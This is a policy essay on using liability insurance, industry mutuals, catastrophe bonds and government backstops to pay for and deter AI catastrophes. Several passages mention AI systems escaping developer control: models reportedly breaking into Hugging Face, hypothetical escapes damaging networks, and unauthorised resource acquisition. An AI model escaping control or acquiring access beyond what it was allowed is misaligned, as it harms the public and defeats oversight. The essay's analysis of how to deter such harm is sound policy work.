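A policy limit caps what an insurer pays, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. Some legal scholars think insurers could also reduce the risk by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. They call this regulation by insurance.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $50 million of expected harm a year. If courts would make the developer pay for the harm, the developer has a reason to buy the safeguard. Full insurance at a fixed price removes that reason, a problem known as moral hazard. The insurer can restore the incentive by taking $50 million off the premium if the developer has the safeguard, or by refusing to cover the developer if it doesn't.

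Each step in this process can fail.

| What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Courts make the developer pay for harm | Nobody can prove what caused the harm, or the developer can't pay |
| The developer buys cover from an outside insurer | It underestimates the danger, or insures itself |
| The insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones | It lacks the data, the experts or the access |
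| The insurer rewards or demands precautions | Competitors offer cover with fewer conditions |
| The precautions reduce harm | They only make lawsuits easier to win |

A developer that would never owe anything has nothing to insure. So insurance probably won't work without liability, as Weil and Arnold argue in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).

Whether insurance makes developers more careful depends partly on the type of liability. In negligence cases, courts often judge a developer's care by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covered the whole industry might therefore prefer to keep standards low, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful, so the insurer gains more from preventing harm than from arguing about fault.

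### A $500 billion company and a $5 trillion harm

Liability deters a company less if it is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes. For example, a developer worth $500 billion might have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm, but its owners can lose only what the company is worth. The table shows how much a safeguard that halved the risk would be worth to the owners and to the public.

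| | Everyone affected | The developer's owners |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a catastrophe | $5 trillion | $500 billion |
| Expected yearly loss without the safeguard | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the safeguard | $2.5 billion | $250 million |
| Most that the safeguard is worth | $2.5 billion a year | $250 million a year |

If the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, it would be a bargain for the public but a bad investment for the owners. Victims would probably collect less than $500 billion, because much of the company's value is expected profit that a catastrophe could destroy.

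In theory, being judgment-proof can also make precautions cheaper. If a company goes bankrupt, its creditors would have taken the money it spent on safety anyway. But if the chance of bankruptcy is 0.1%, each dollar of safety spending still costs the company 99.9 cents on average.

Insurance can do little about a gap this large. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Even added to everything the developer owned, that would raise the money available from only 10% of the harm to 10.4%. Insurance makes much more difference to a start-up worth $1 billion that could cause $20 billion of harm. Without insurance, its owners would consider only a twentieth of that harm, whereas a well-priced premium would reflect all of it.

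The article concludes that judgment-proofness isn't the main problem for the largest developers, which could pay a $20 billion claim themselves. Trout had argued the opposite in earlier work. In 2025 the article left open whether Anthropic could pay such a claim, but by October 2026 the company held more than six times that amount, which strengthens the conclusion. The conclusion still holds only for losses that insurers could cover, because every developer is judgment-proof against a $5 trillion harm.

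Trout thinks other pressures matter more. Developers are racing for market share, and some may fear falling behind more than they fear a lawsuit. Safety research also helps competitors who didn't pay for it, and one company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation. Start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and the company that most underestimates the danger may be the most willing to race ahead.

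Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $80 billion in cash for accidents, and uses this to argue that money at risk isn't all that matters. But it is also a reason to doubt that premiums would change developers' behavior much. A $2 billion policy priced at 10% of its limit would cost $200 million a year, or 0.15% of what Anthropic had on hand. The case for compulsory insurance therefore depends much more on what insurers could require of developers than on what they would charge.

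### The case for compulsory catastrophe cover

Insurers try hardest to prevent losses when they have a few large customers. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. An insurer facing a possible catastrophe also can't wait until claims come in to find out which customers are dangerous. Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones. Competition can discourage prevention, because an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival that offers a lower price.

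Car insurance provides some of the best examples of insurers reducing risk. American insurers fund crash tests and campaigned for compulsory airbags. In one study that Trout cites, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still. But another study found that car insurance led to more dangerous driving overall. Pollution insurance seems to have reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse.

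*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) adds the example of workers' compensation. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved over that period, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to insurers.

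Trout's 2025 article proposes a compulsory scheme based on these conditions. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy cover, and only for specified catastrophes. Each policy would need a limit of at least $2 billion and couldn't exclude biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. A broader requirement with limits of around $100 million would spread insurers' attention over many customers and small claims, and insurers would probably exclude the worst events.

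Developers also couldn't insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Raising a captive's premium only moves money within the same group, and the captive's managers answer to the parent company. This objection is weaker when a captive passes most of its risk to outside reinsurers, because they would have their own money at stake and could demand precautions. If the largest developers insured themselves, smaller ones might also struggle to find cover.

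Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. Trout expects nobody would voluntarily sell cover above $500 million. The government would then have to encourage developers to form a mutual, or force insurers to cover the risk together.

Some bills before Congress would rely on private auditors instead of insurers. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, the largest developers would hire licensed organisations to check how they manage risk. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that approves a dangerous system, by contrast, has to pay when the system causes harm.

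That reasoning works only up to the policy limit. An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount whether the harm is $3 billion or $5 trillion, so it has no financial reason to focus on the worst events. Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake in an extreme catastrophe than a paid auditor does. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also argues that many precautions help prevent both smaller losses and extreme catastrophes. Better containment, for example, could have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, and might also help prevent a much worse escape.

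### What insurers did for reactor safety

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers reactor owners' liability to the public, adjusts its premiums after inspecting their plants. Research cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found that the pool's ratings tend to agree with the findings of federal regulators and the industry's own inspectors.

The pool may also have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers were assuming about one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government study had estimated one for every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents produced a figure closer to the insurers'. But the insurers may have been closer to the truth partly because their premiums include an extra charge for uncertainty.

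None of this prevented the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which the pool was already insuring. Congress had also made reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant, but that hadn't led them to supervise each other.

After the accident, the owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and shares good practice. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures only INPO members and now takes INPO's inspections into account when setting premiums. INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but in one case it gave regulators damaging information about a plant owner, whose two top executives then lost their jobs.

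Serious safety incidents at American reactors have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its supervision after Three Mile Island, and it can take away an operator's licence. Scholars of the industry argue that INPO stayed effective partly because its members feared stricter regulation. Owners also earn more when their plants run without interruption. No comparable group of American reactors operated without INPO and NEIL, so nobody can separate their effect from that of regulation and the owners' own incentives. INPO probably deserves more credit than NEIL, because INPO inspects the plants and NEIL adds a financial penalty for poor results.

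NEIL is also an imperfect model for liability insurance because it pays for damage to its members' own plants. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost far more than the public's claims, so reactor owners had good reason to prevent accidents even if they didn't care about harm to the public. An AI model that helped someone start a pandemic might leave its developer's data centres undamaged, so the developer might not have the same incentive.

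Fear for the industry's reputation could give developers a similar reason to supervise each other, but it can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other nuclear plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

### How cyber insurers handled security

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would study claims to learn which defences worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this didn't happen.

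Companies had to report breaches of personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, so insurers had little data about those other attacks. The surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers mostly assessed customers with long questionnaires. A company could truthfully report using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers based premiums on a customer's revenue and industry, so better security saved the customer little. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by the same two scholars, adds that brokers and customers press insurers to keep their checks light, and an insurer that insists on a thorough inspection may lose the sale.

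Insurers also supply lawyers to oversee the investigation after an attack. These lawyers sometimes keep findings out of written reports, because people suing the insured company could use them to prove negligence. This can save money in court, but it may prevent the insurer and the insured company from learning which defences failed.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be at least as bad for AI, because experts don't agree on how to make it safe and most insurers lack the specialists to inspect it. They want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers to act.

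The comparison with cyber insurance fits the many businesses that use AI better than the few companies that develop frontier models. A cyber insurer can't afford to send engineers to every small customer, but an insurer with $2 billion at stake on a single developer could pay for a detailed inspection. It would still have to find inspectors, and most people who understand these models well work for the developers.

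### Did insurers improve security after the ransomware losses?

Trout replies that cyber insurers have learned from their mistakes. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, and they generally require multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. But CSIS notes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the infrastructure to verify customers' security.

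Trout points out in a 2025 article that claims as a share of premiums returned to normal after the ransomware surge. This shows that insurers corrected their prices, but not that they prevented attacks. If claims equal $70 of every $100 in premiums and the insurer doubles its prices, the share falls from 70% to 35% even if the number of attacks stays the same.

A better test would compare similar companies, some of which adopted a security measure only because their insurer required it. Neither Trout nor Schwarcz and Wolff cite such a study. Insurers very likely helped spread some useful measures, but software companies and governments also promoted multi-factor authentication. It is unclear how many attacks the insurers' requirements prevented.

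Timing is also a problem in applying this example to AI. Cyber insurers became stricter after paying thousands of claims that they could afford. An insurer that started to inspect frontier developers properly only after a catastrophe would be too late.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for uninsurable catastrophes that nearly happened. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and did $100 million of damage before engineers stopped it, the developer would compensate the victims as usual. The court would then add punitive damages, which normally punish especially bad conduct, to reflect the much greater harm the developer had risked.

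The developer in the earlier example could pay only $500 billion of a $5 trillion harm, leaving $4.5 trillion unpaid. If there are *N* near misses for every catastrophe, the punitive damages for each should be

$4.5 trillion ÷ *N*

With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, that is $4.5 billion per near miss. The developer would expect one near miss a year, since the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. The owners' expected loss from a catastrophe adds $500 million a year, which brings the total to $5 billion, the same as the expected harm. The developer would then have the right incentive to buy the $1 billion safeguard.

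But nobody knows *N*. A jury that thought it was 100 would award $45 billion in damages, while one that thought it was 10,000 would award $450 million. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such estimates would vary widely and ignore much of the available information. Courts may also struggle to find events that reliably indicate a risk of catastrophe. Trout doubts that such an indirect and unpredictable penalty would make developers more careful, and suggests they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers.

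Trout also warns that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. For $100 million of actual damage, a ratio of nine to one would allow about $900 million, a fifth of what the formula requires.

Large penalties for near misses could also encourage developers to hide incidents that other developers could learn from. States including California and New York generally don't let insurers pay punitive damages. That keeps the cost on the developer, as Weil would want, but its insurer might then have little reason to press for precautions against the incidents that lead to those damages.

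As an alternative, Trout suggests that the government charge developers a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk each time they train a very large model. The government once charged nuclear operators a similar fee for its promise to cover accidents, but based it on a reactor's maximum power, so running a plant more carefully did not lower the fee. Trout would survey many experts, including the developers, and reward answers that were more common than respondents had predicted. In theory this encourages honesty, provided each expert expects most of the others to be honest.

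The fee also depends on a probability that nobody can check. The fee's advantage over punitive damages is that a developer would know the amount before training the model, while the developer could still change its plans.

### Evidence that could change each side's view

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to manage crashes of self-driving cars, because the crashes are hard to hide and could provide plenty of data. To extend that view to frontier AI, they would need evidence that insurers had charged two developers of similar size different premiums because one had better safeguards, and that developers had fewer serious incidents after insurers demanded changes.

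Trout's case would be much weaker if a specialist insurer with a few large customers and full access to their systems still relied on questionnaires. Trout argues that even crude premiums would discourage developers from expanding too fast, because premiums would rise with a company's scale. But the effect of premiums of $200 million a year would be hard to detect at the largest developers, so a more revealing test is whether the insurer ever refuses cover. Under a compulsory scheme, a refusal could force one of the world's most valuable companies to stop training or selling its models, so the insurer would come under enormous pressure to give in.

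Weil's argument depends on whether the precautions that reduce ordinary claims also make extreme catastrophes less likely. If insurers mostly paid claims over copyright and bad advice, they might demand better content filters and give little attention to containment. Detailed investigations of serious incidents could show which precautions had failed and whether insurers had asked for them.

These tests need information that developers may prefer to keep private. Trout welcomes California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, as do Schwarcz and Wolff. But the law limits fines to $1 million, even for a major incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. A developer facing a large lawsuit might lose much more by revealing a safety failure than by breaking the reporting law.

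## Who would pay for an AI catastrophe: private layers, mutuals and the state

A compulsory $2 billion policy, the minimum Trout proposes, would pay for 2% of a $100 billion catastrophe. American law has no scheme for dividing the other 98%. Congress backs insurers against terrorism losses, but that program would not cover most harm from AI.

### What the terrorism program would leave out

The Treasury Secretary can certify an attack only if an individual or group committed it to coerce the population or the government, according to the Federal Insurance Office. The attack must also have caused damage in the United States, with exceptions for some aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions. The table applies these rules to five events.

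| Event | Could the Secretary certify it? |
|---|---|
| Terrorists use an AI model to shut down an American power grid | Yes |
| Criminals use a model to extort money from hospitals | Probably not, because they want money |
| A defect in a model disrupts thousands of companies | No, because nobody attacked anyone |
| An AI system escapes its developer's control and damages networks | Probably not, because no person committed the act |
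| Terrorists use an American model against a European city | No, because the damage is abroad |

Even after the attack on the grid, the developer's own insurance might not qualify. The program includes general and products liability but leaves out professional liability, which includes the "errors and omissions" policies that technology companies often buy to insure against faulty services. An insurer could also rely on a general AI exclusion, since the duty to offer terrorism cover doesn't override exclusions that apply whatever the cause. The grid's owner and injured workers could still benefit through property and workers' compensation policies.

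The program could be very generous in one unusual case. Suppose a developer's captive earned $50 million in eligible premiums, which would make its deductible $10 million. If it owed $10 billion in product liability claims from a certified attack, the government would pay about $8 billion. Commercial policyholders, such as dentists and florists, would later repay that through a surcharge, so they would bear most of the AI developer's liability. The captive would still have to pay the other $2 billion itself, and its regulator might not let it promise so much coverage for so little premium.

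### One tower and three losses

Most proposals for a new scheme borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents through layers of private insurance and industry assessments. Stetler wants compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool, and federal reinsurance for the worst losses. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also uses the Act as its model. Trout and colleagues outline a scheme in which private companies bear the first layers of loss and the government covers the excess.

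None of them can establish with confidence how large each layer should be, so the amounts here are only illustrative. Private insurers pay the first $1 billion. Five developers share the next $15 billion equally, through assessments after the event. The government pays for losses between $16 billion and $100 billion. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Loss | Private insurers | Each developer | All five developers | Government | Unpaid |
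|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 84 | 900 |

Ordinary insurance alone would cover the $500 million loss. The assessments help most with the $20 billion loss, because they would pay three-quarters of it. After a $1 trillion loss, the whole tower would pay victims 10 cents on the dollar. Victims could collect more only if the responsible developer had other assets or Congress voted more money.

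The government's $4 billion share of the $20 billion loss is hard to justify if the responsible developer can afford it. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. The scheme could require the developer to exhaust its own assets before the government pays anything. Taxpayers would still face a real risk, because the developer may have spent its cash on computing power by the time a catastrophe happens.

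Stetler would instead have the industry pool absorb "recurring, non-catastrophic losses". Private insurers already handle recurring losses well, and a pool would make careful developers pay for careless ones year after year. The pool is more useful for losses too large for one insurer.

A firm government promise to cover losses up to $100 billion would also go further than the Price-Anderson Act does for large reactors, because Congress has promised only to consider relief for losses above the private layers.

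### Sharing among five developers

A $15 billion assessment split among 95 reactors comes to about $158 million per reactor, or about 1% of the total. Split among five AI developers, it comes to $3 billion each, or 20%. The difference is smaller if we compare developers with nuclear companies, because some of those companies own many reactors. An owner of 20 would owe about $3.2 billion.

A developer in this pool would owe $3 billion whether it or a competitor caused the catastrophe, so it would have good reason to find out how its competitors work. Trout and colleagues want a mutual to use this incentive. Its members would insure each other, agree on good practice and pay for safety research that none would fund alone. Traditional insurers would contribute expertise, but Trout and colleagues don't expect them to supply most of the money.

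But a mutual of five similar companies can't diversify much. If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer responsible, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each. If a second failed, the remaining three would owe $5 billion each, possibly while their customers were abandoning AI or after a government had ordered the companies to stop selling it.

Equal shares would also keep out start-ups, which can't promise $3 billion. Sharing by revenue would let them in, but a developer with 2% of the industry's revenue would owe only $300 million, even if its model could do as much damage as anyone's. A foreign developer that publishes a model for anyone to download might never join.

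Trout and colleagues also discuss residual liability, under which the rest of the industry pays whatever the responsible company can't. If one of five developers caused $50 billion of harm and could pay only $20 billion, the other four would owe $7.5 billion each. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds a similar mechanism in a 1975 amendment to Price-Anderson. Residual liability gives competitors a strong motive to police each other, but it is fair only if they have the power to do so. A mutual would need the right to inspect and penalise its members, and antitrust law might have to allow it.

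Businesses that use AI could form their own mutuals. Leung and colleagues think this is plausible in industries whose members use AI in similar ways. The members would pay small losses themselves and buy reinsurance for large ones. But hospitals that all used the same model could all claim at once, so Leung and colleagues also suggest relying on more than one model provider, which needs no new institution.

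### What investors could add

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside both industries. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that developers sponsor them directly. Until a defined AI disaster happened, the developer would pay investors a yearly coupon:

Coupon = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year and would want a risk multiple of 4 to 6. The coupon would then be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. A $5 billion market would fill only 6% of the government's $84 billion layer and would cost developers $500 million to $700 million a year.

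The coupon would vary with a safety index based on outside evaluations, so safer developers would pay less. At the initial size, the saving would be tiny. Cutting the coupon from 14% to 10% on $100 million of cover would save a developer $4 million a year.

The bond also needs a rule for when investors lose their money. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, would be faster but might not match the harm done. A third option is to use the industry's total AI losses, which avoids arguments over which company was at fault but weakens each company's incentive to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow after a measurable event and releasing it after a court ruling. Investors might then wait years to learn whether they had lost anything.

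Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might also stay away because they suspect that developers know more about the danger than they do, a problem that Trout and colleagues emphasise, or because an AI disaster would probably also cut the value of their technology shares. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by betting against those shares, but the hedge would cost money.

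### When to promise public money

CSIS advises Congress to prepare a federal backstop but introduce it in stages. The government would first collect reports of AI incidents in a confidential database like the one pilots use to report near misses. State regulators would map which AI losses insurers have excluded. Federal money would come later and cover only losses above what insurers and developers can pay. CSIS warns that a backstop created before these data exist would be "authorized in the dark".

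Incident reports would help insurers price the first $1 billion, but they would be much less useful for the public layer, which pays only for events far worse than any in the database. More than two decades of terrorism insurance have not established how often a large attack will happen. Congress probably wouldn't have good data on AI catastrophes until one had happened. A better reason to proceed in stages is to learn how much private companies can bear before promising to cover the rest.

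CSIS quotes the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who predict that worries about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies pay some claims and a specialist market will grow. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing. But a government's promise to pay can change what developers do even if the government never has to pay. Abraham and Sharkey could also be right about ordinary claims but wrong about catastrophes.

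Leung and colleagues consider a federal backstop the structure with the most capacity but the weakest political prospects, since no shared AI failure has yet forced Congress to act. Congress could set strict terms now, while developers can operate without its help, but it would have little time to bargain after a disaster, as when it rescued the airlines in 2001.

The law would also have to define what it covers. CSIS wants it to specify the type of model failure, the size of loss and the official who decides. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". If criminals used a model to find a flaw in hospital software, then exploited the flaw with tools they wrote themselves, lawyers could argue for years about whether AI caused the damage. A simpler rule would count all judgments and settlements against the covered developers, whatever the technical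 cause. But it would slow payments, so victims would need advances for urgent costs.

### Who pays for the public layer

Terrorism schemes differ in whom they charge and whether they charge before or after an attack. The table shows what each choice would mean for the $84 billion layer. The fee is based on an assumed 1% yearly chance of a loss that uses up the whole layer. The recoveries are spread over ten years and exclude interest.

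| Who pays | When | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers | Before | $168 million a year each | Nobody knows the true chance |
| Five developers | Afterwards | $1.68 billion a year each | Some may have failed or closed |
| All commercial policyholders | Afterwards | About 2.6% of eligible premiums | Most had no part in the disaster |
| Taxpayers | Afterwards | $84 billion in total | Developers pay nothing |

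The fees would take a century to add up to $84 billion, so the government would almost certainly have to borrow to pay claims. The main use of the fees is to make developers take account of the risk while they can still reduce it. Developers would pass some of the cost on to their customers, which seems reasonable because those customers benefit from AI.

A surcharge on the surviving developers after a catastrophe could supplement the fee, but it is a poor substitute because the catastrophe could also destroy the companies that are supposed to pay. Spreading the surcharge over all commercial insurance would solve that problem, but businesses that never used the model that caused the losses would also have to pay.

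### Setting the fee by survey

Trout's proposed fee on training runs would not need loss data. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and the surveyed experts would estimate only the probabilities. The fee would rise with the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. The government would indemnify developers without an insurer in between, and participation would be compulsory above a certain amount of computing power.

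The survey rewards honesty through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. In a simplified form, the score for an answer is

ln(share who gave it ÷ share whom respondents predicted would give it)

Suppose experts must choose between a low and a high estimate of a danger. On average, they predict that 15% will choose the high one, but 30% do. Everyone who chose the high estimate scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and everyone who chose the low one scores ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. The method works because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Someone who privately believes the high estimate should therefore expect it to be more common than the group predicts, and so should choose it.

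Developers have a reason to lie, because lower estimates mean lower fees. If a $1 billion fee depended on the average of 200 answers, a developer that answered zero instead of the average would save $5 million. The reward for honesty would have to exceed that. Alternatively, the agency could ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's own fee. The developer might then exaggerate the danger, because its answer would affect only its competitors' fees. Trout accepts that developers would gain by raising each other's fees, and sees this as a safeguard against collusion to keep all fees low. Trout would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure most respondents were independent.

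These measures might lead experts to answer honestly, but honest experts can all be wrong. In 2004, terrorism specialists gave RMS their estimates of large attacks, which now look too high for the decade that followed, though nobody has suggested that the specialists were dishonest.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a matching formula. If developers contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on to a project, its total funding is

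(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

A project that one developer supports with $100 million gets no public money. If four developers give $25 million each, the government adds $300 million, bringing the total to $400 million. The formula favours research that several competitors find useful. But money spent on research isn't available for victims, so the government would have to borrow the full cost of any claims.

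### Conditions, caps, expiry dates and harm abroad

A promise made in advance lets the government ask for something in return. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, more transparency and financial contributions. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether models help people build weapons, which no private evaluator could produce. CSIS would have licensed private organisations check developers' safety. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five of them in a trial from July 2027. (Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS research.)

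If the government refuses to pay because a developer broke the scheme's conditions, the victims suffer. The scheme could instead pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer, with no cap on the amount.

Trout proposes making developers strictly and exclusively liable, which would make claims easier to predict. Trout would also cap their liability, but the case for that is weaker because policy limits already protect insurers, so a cap would mainly protect shareholders. Congress capped nuclear liability partly because it feared that companies wouldn't build reactors otherwise. Anthropic, by contrast, raised $81.3 billion from investors in November 2026 without a cap.

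Trout also wants the program to expire or shift more responsibility to private companies over time. A fixed expiry date works badly for AI, because a model released in 2030 might cause harm in 2036, and its developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Cover could last as long as the model does, but the government would then stay exposed long after it had collected the fee. Raising the private layers gradually seems better. If the $16 billion that insurers and developers bear grew by 10% a year, it would reach about $41 billion in ten years, and the public layer would shrink to $59 billion without Congress having to meet a deadline.

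Terrorism schemes mostly avoid the problem of harm abroad by covering damage at home, but a faulty AI model would affect users in many countries at once. Suppose half of the $20 billion loss fell on foreigners, and the $16 billion from insurers and developers was split equally between American and foreign victims. Each group would receive $8 billion of the $10 billion it had lost. A public layer restricted to domestic harm would pay the Americans' remaining $2 billion and leave the foreign victims $2 billion short.

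The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, a nuclear treaty in force since 2015, partly addresses harm that crosses borders. Member countries contribute to a common fund after a very large nuclear accident, and half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. To set up a similar fund for AI, countries would have to agree on which country a model belongs to when a company trains it in one place, runs it in another and sells it everywhere.

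### Does a backstop subsidise danger?

Suppose a developer has a 1% annual chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. The table shows who would receive that benefit, in millions of dollars a year. Without a backstop, the developer could pay the full $100 billion. In the two versions with a backstop, it owes only its share of the tower.

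| Who benefits from the safeguard | No backstop | Free backstop | Backstop with a fee that matches the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 500 | 20 | 440 |
| The other four developers | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| The government | 0 | 420 | 0 |

With a free backstop, the safeguard would save the developer only $20 million, so the developer would not buy it. Of that saving, $5 million would come from a lower insurance premium and the rest from a smaller expected assessment. If the government charged the developer a fee equal to its own expected loss, and cut the fee when the developer became safer, the safeguard would pay for itself again.

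The objection therefore holds when public cover is free or badly priced, as it often is. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made insurers less careful. Stetler cites flood insurance as one precedent, but Congress cancelled $16 billion of the federal flood program's debt in 2017, after years in which premiums had fallen far short of losses. Political pressure could push AI fees down too, especially if a government sees insurance as a way to speed up adoption. China's guidelines of March 2026 openly treat insurance this way, according to CSIS, and call for a national risk reserve to support insurance for favoured technologies.

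Supporters reply that the government would pay anyway. If developers expect a rescue, they already have a free backstop, and a formal scheme would at least let the government charge for it. Economists call the expectation of a rescue charity hazard. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, it arises only when the disaster is large enough to provoke an emergency response and the government considers the industry too important to let fail. The article notes that administrations of both parties increasingly see AI as critical to the economy and national security. Help could also be indirect, such as cheap loans or generous contracts.

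*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) argues that sharing terrorism losses by a fixed rule avoids improvised bailouts. The airlines' rescue was one such bailout, and Congress asked for no safety improvements in return.

This reply is convincing about victims, whom a government would find very hard to abandon, but less so about shareholders. After a disaster, the government could compensate victims, let the developer go bankrupt and keep its useful services running under new owners. An explicit promise to protect the company would make a possible rescue certain. The public layer is easiest to defend if it guarantees payment to victims, charges developers in advance and lets the government claim the responsible company's remaining assets.

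### Losses beyond a state's means

No fund can cover losses beyond a state's means. The United States could borrow $84 billion quickly, and perhaps the $900 billion that the tower leaves unpaid after a $1 trillion loss. It could not cover the losses from a pandemic several times worse than COVID-19, because tax revenue would be falling and lenders would be facing losses of their own. Trout acknowledges that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks.

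A fee charged beforehand could still discourage such risks, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay afterwards. But the amount would be close to arbitrary. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which puts the deaths of all 340 million Americans at about $4,400 trillion. If a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of causing that, the fee would be $4.4 billion. At one in 10,000 it would be $440 billion, which no developer could pay. Experts can't reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so a government that chose between them would in effect be deciding whether to permit the training run. It could do that more directly by requiring a licence.
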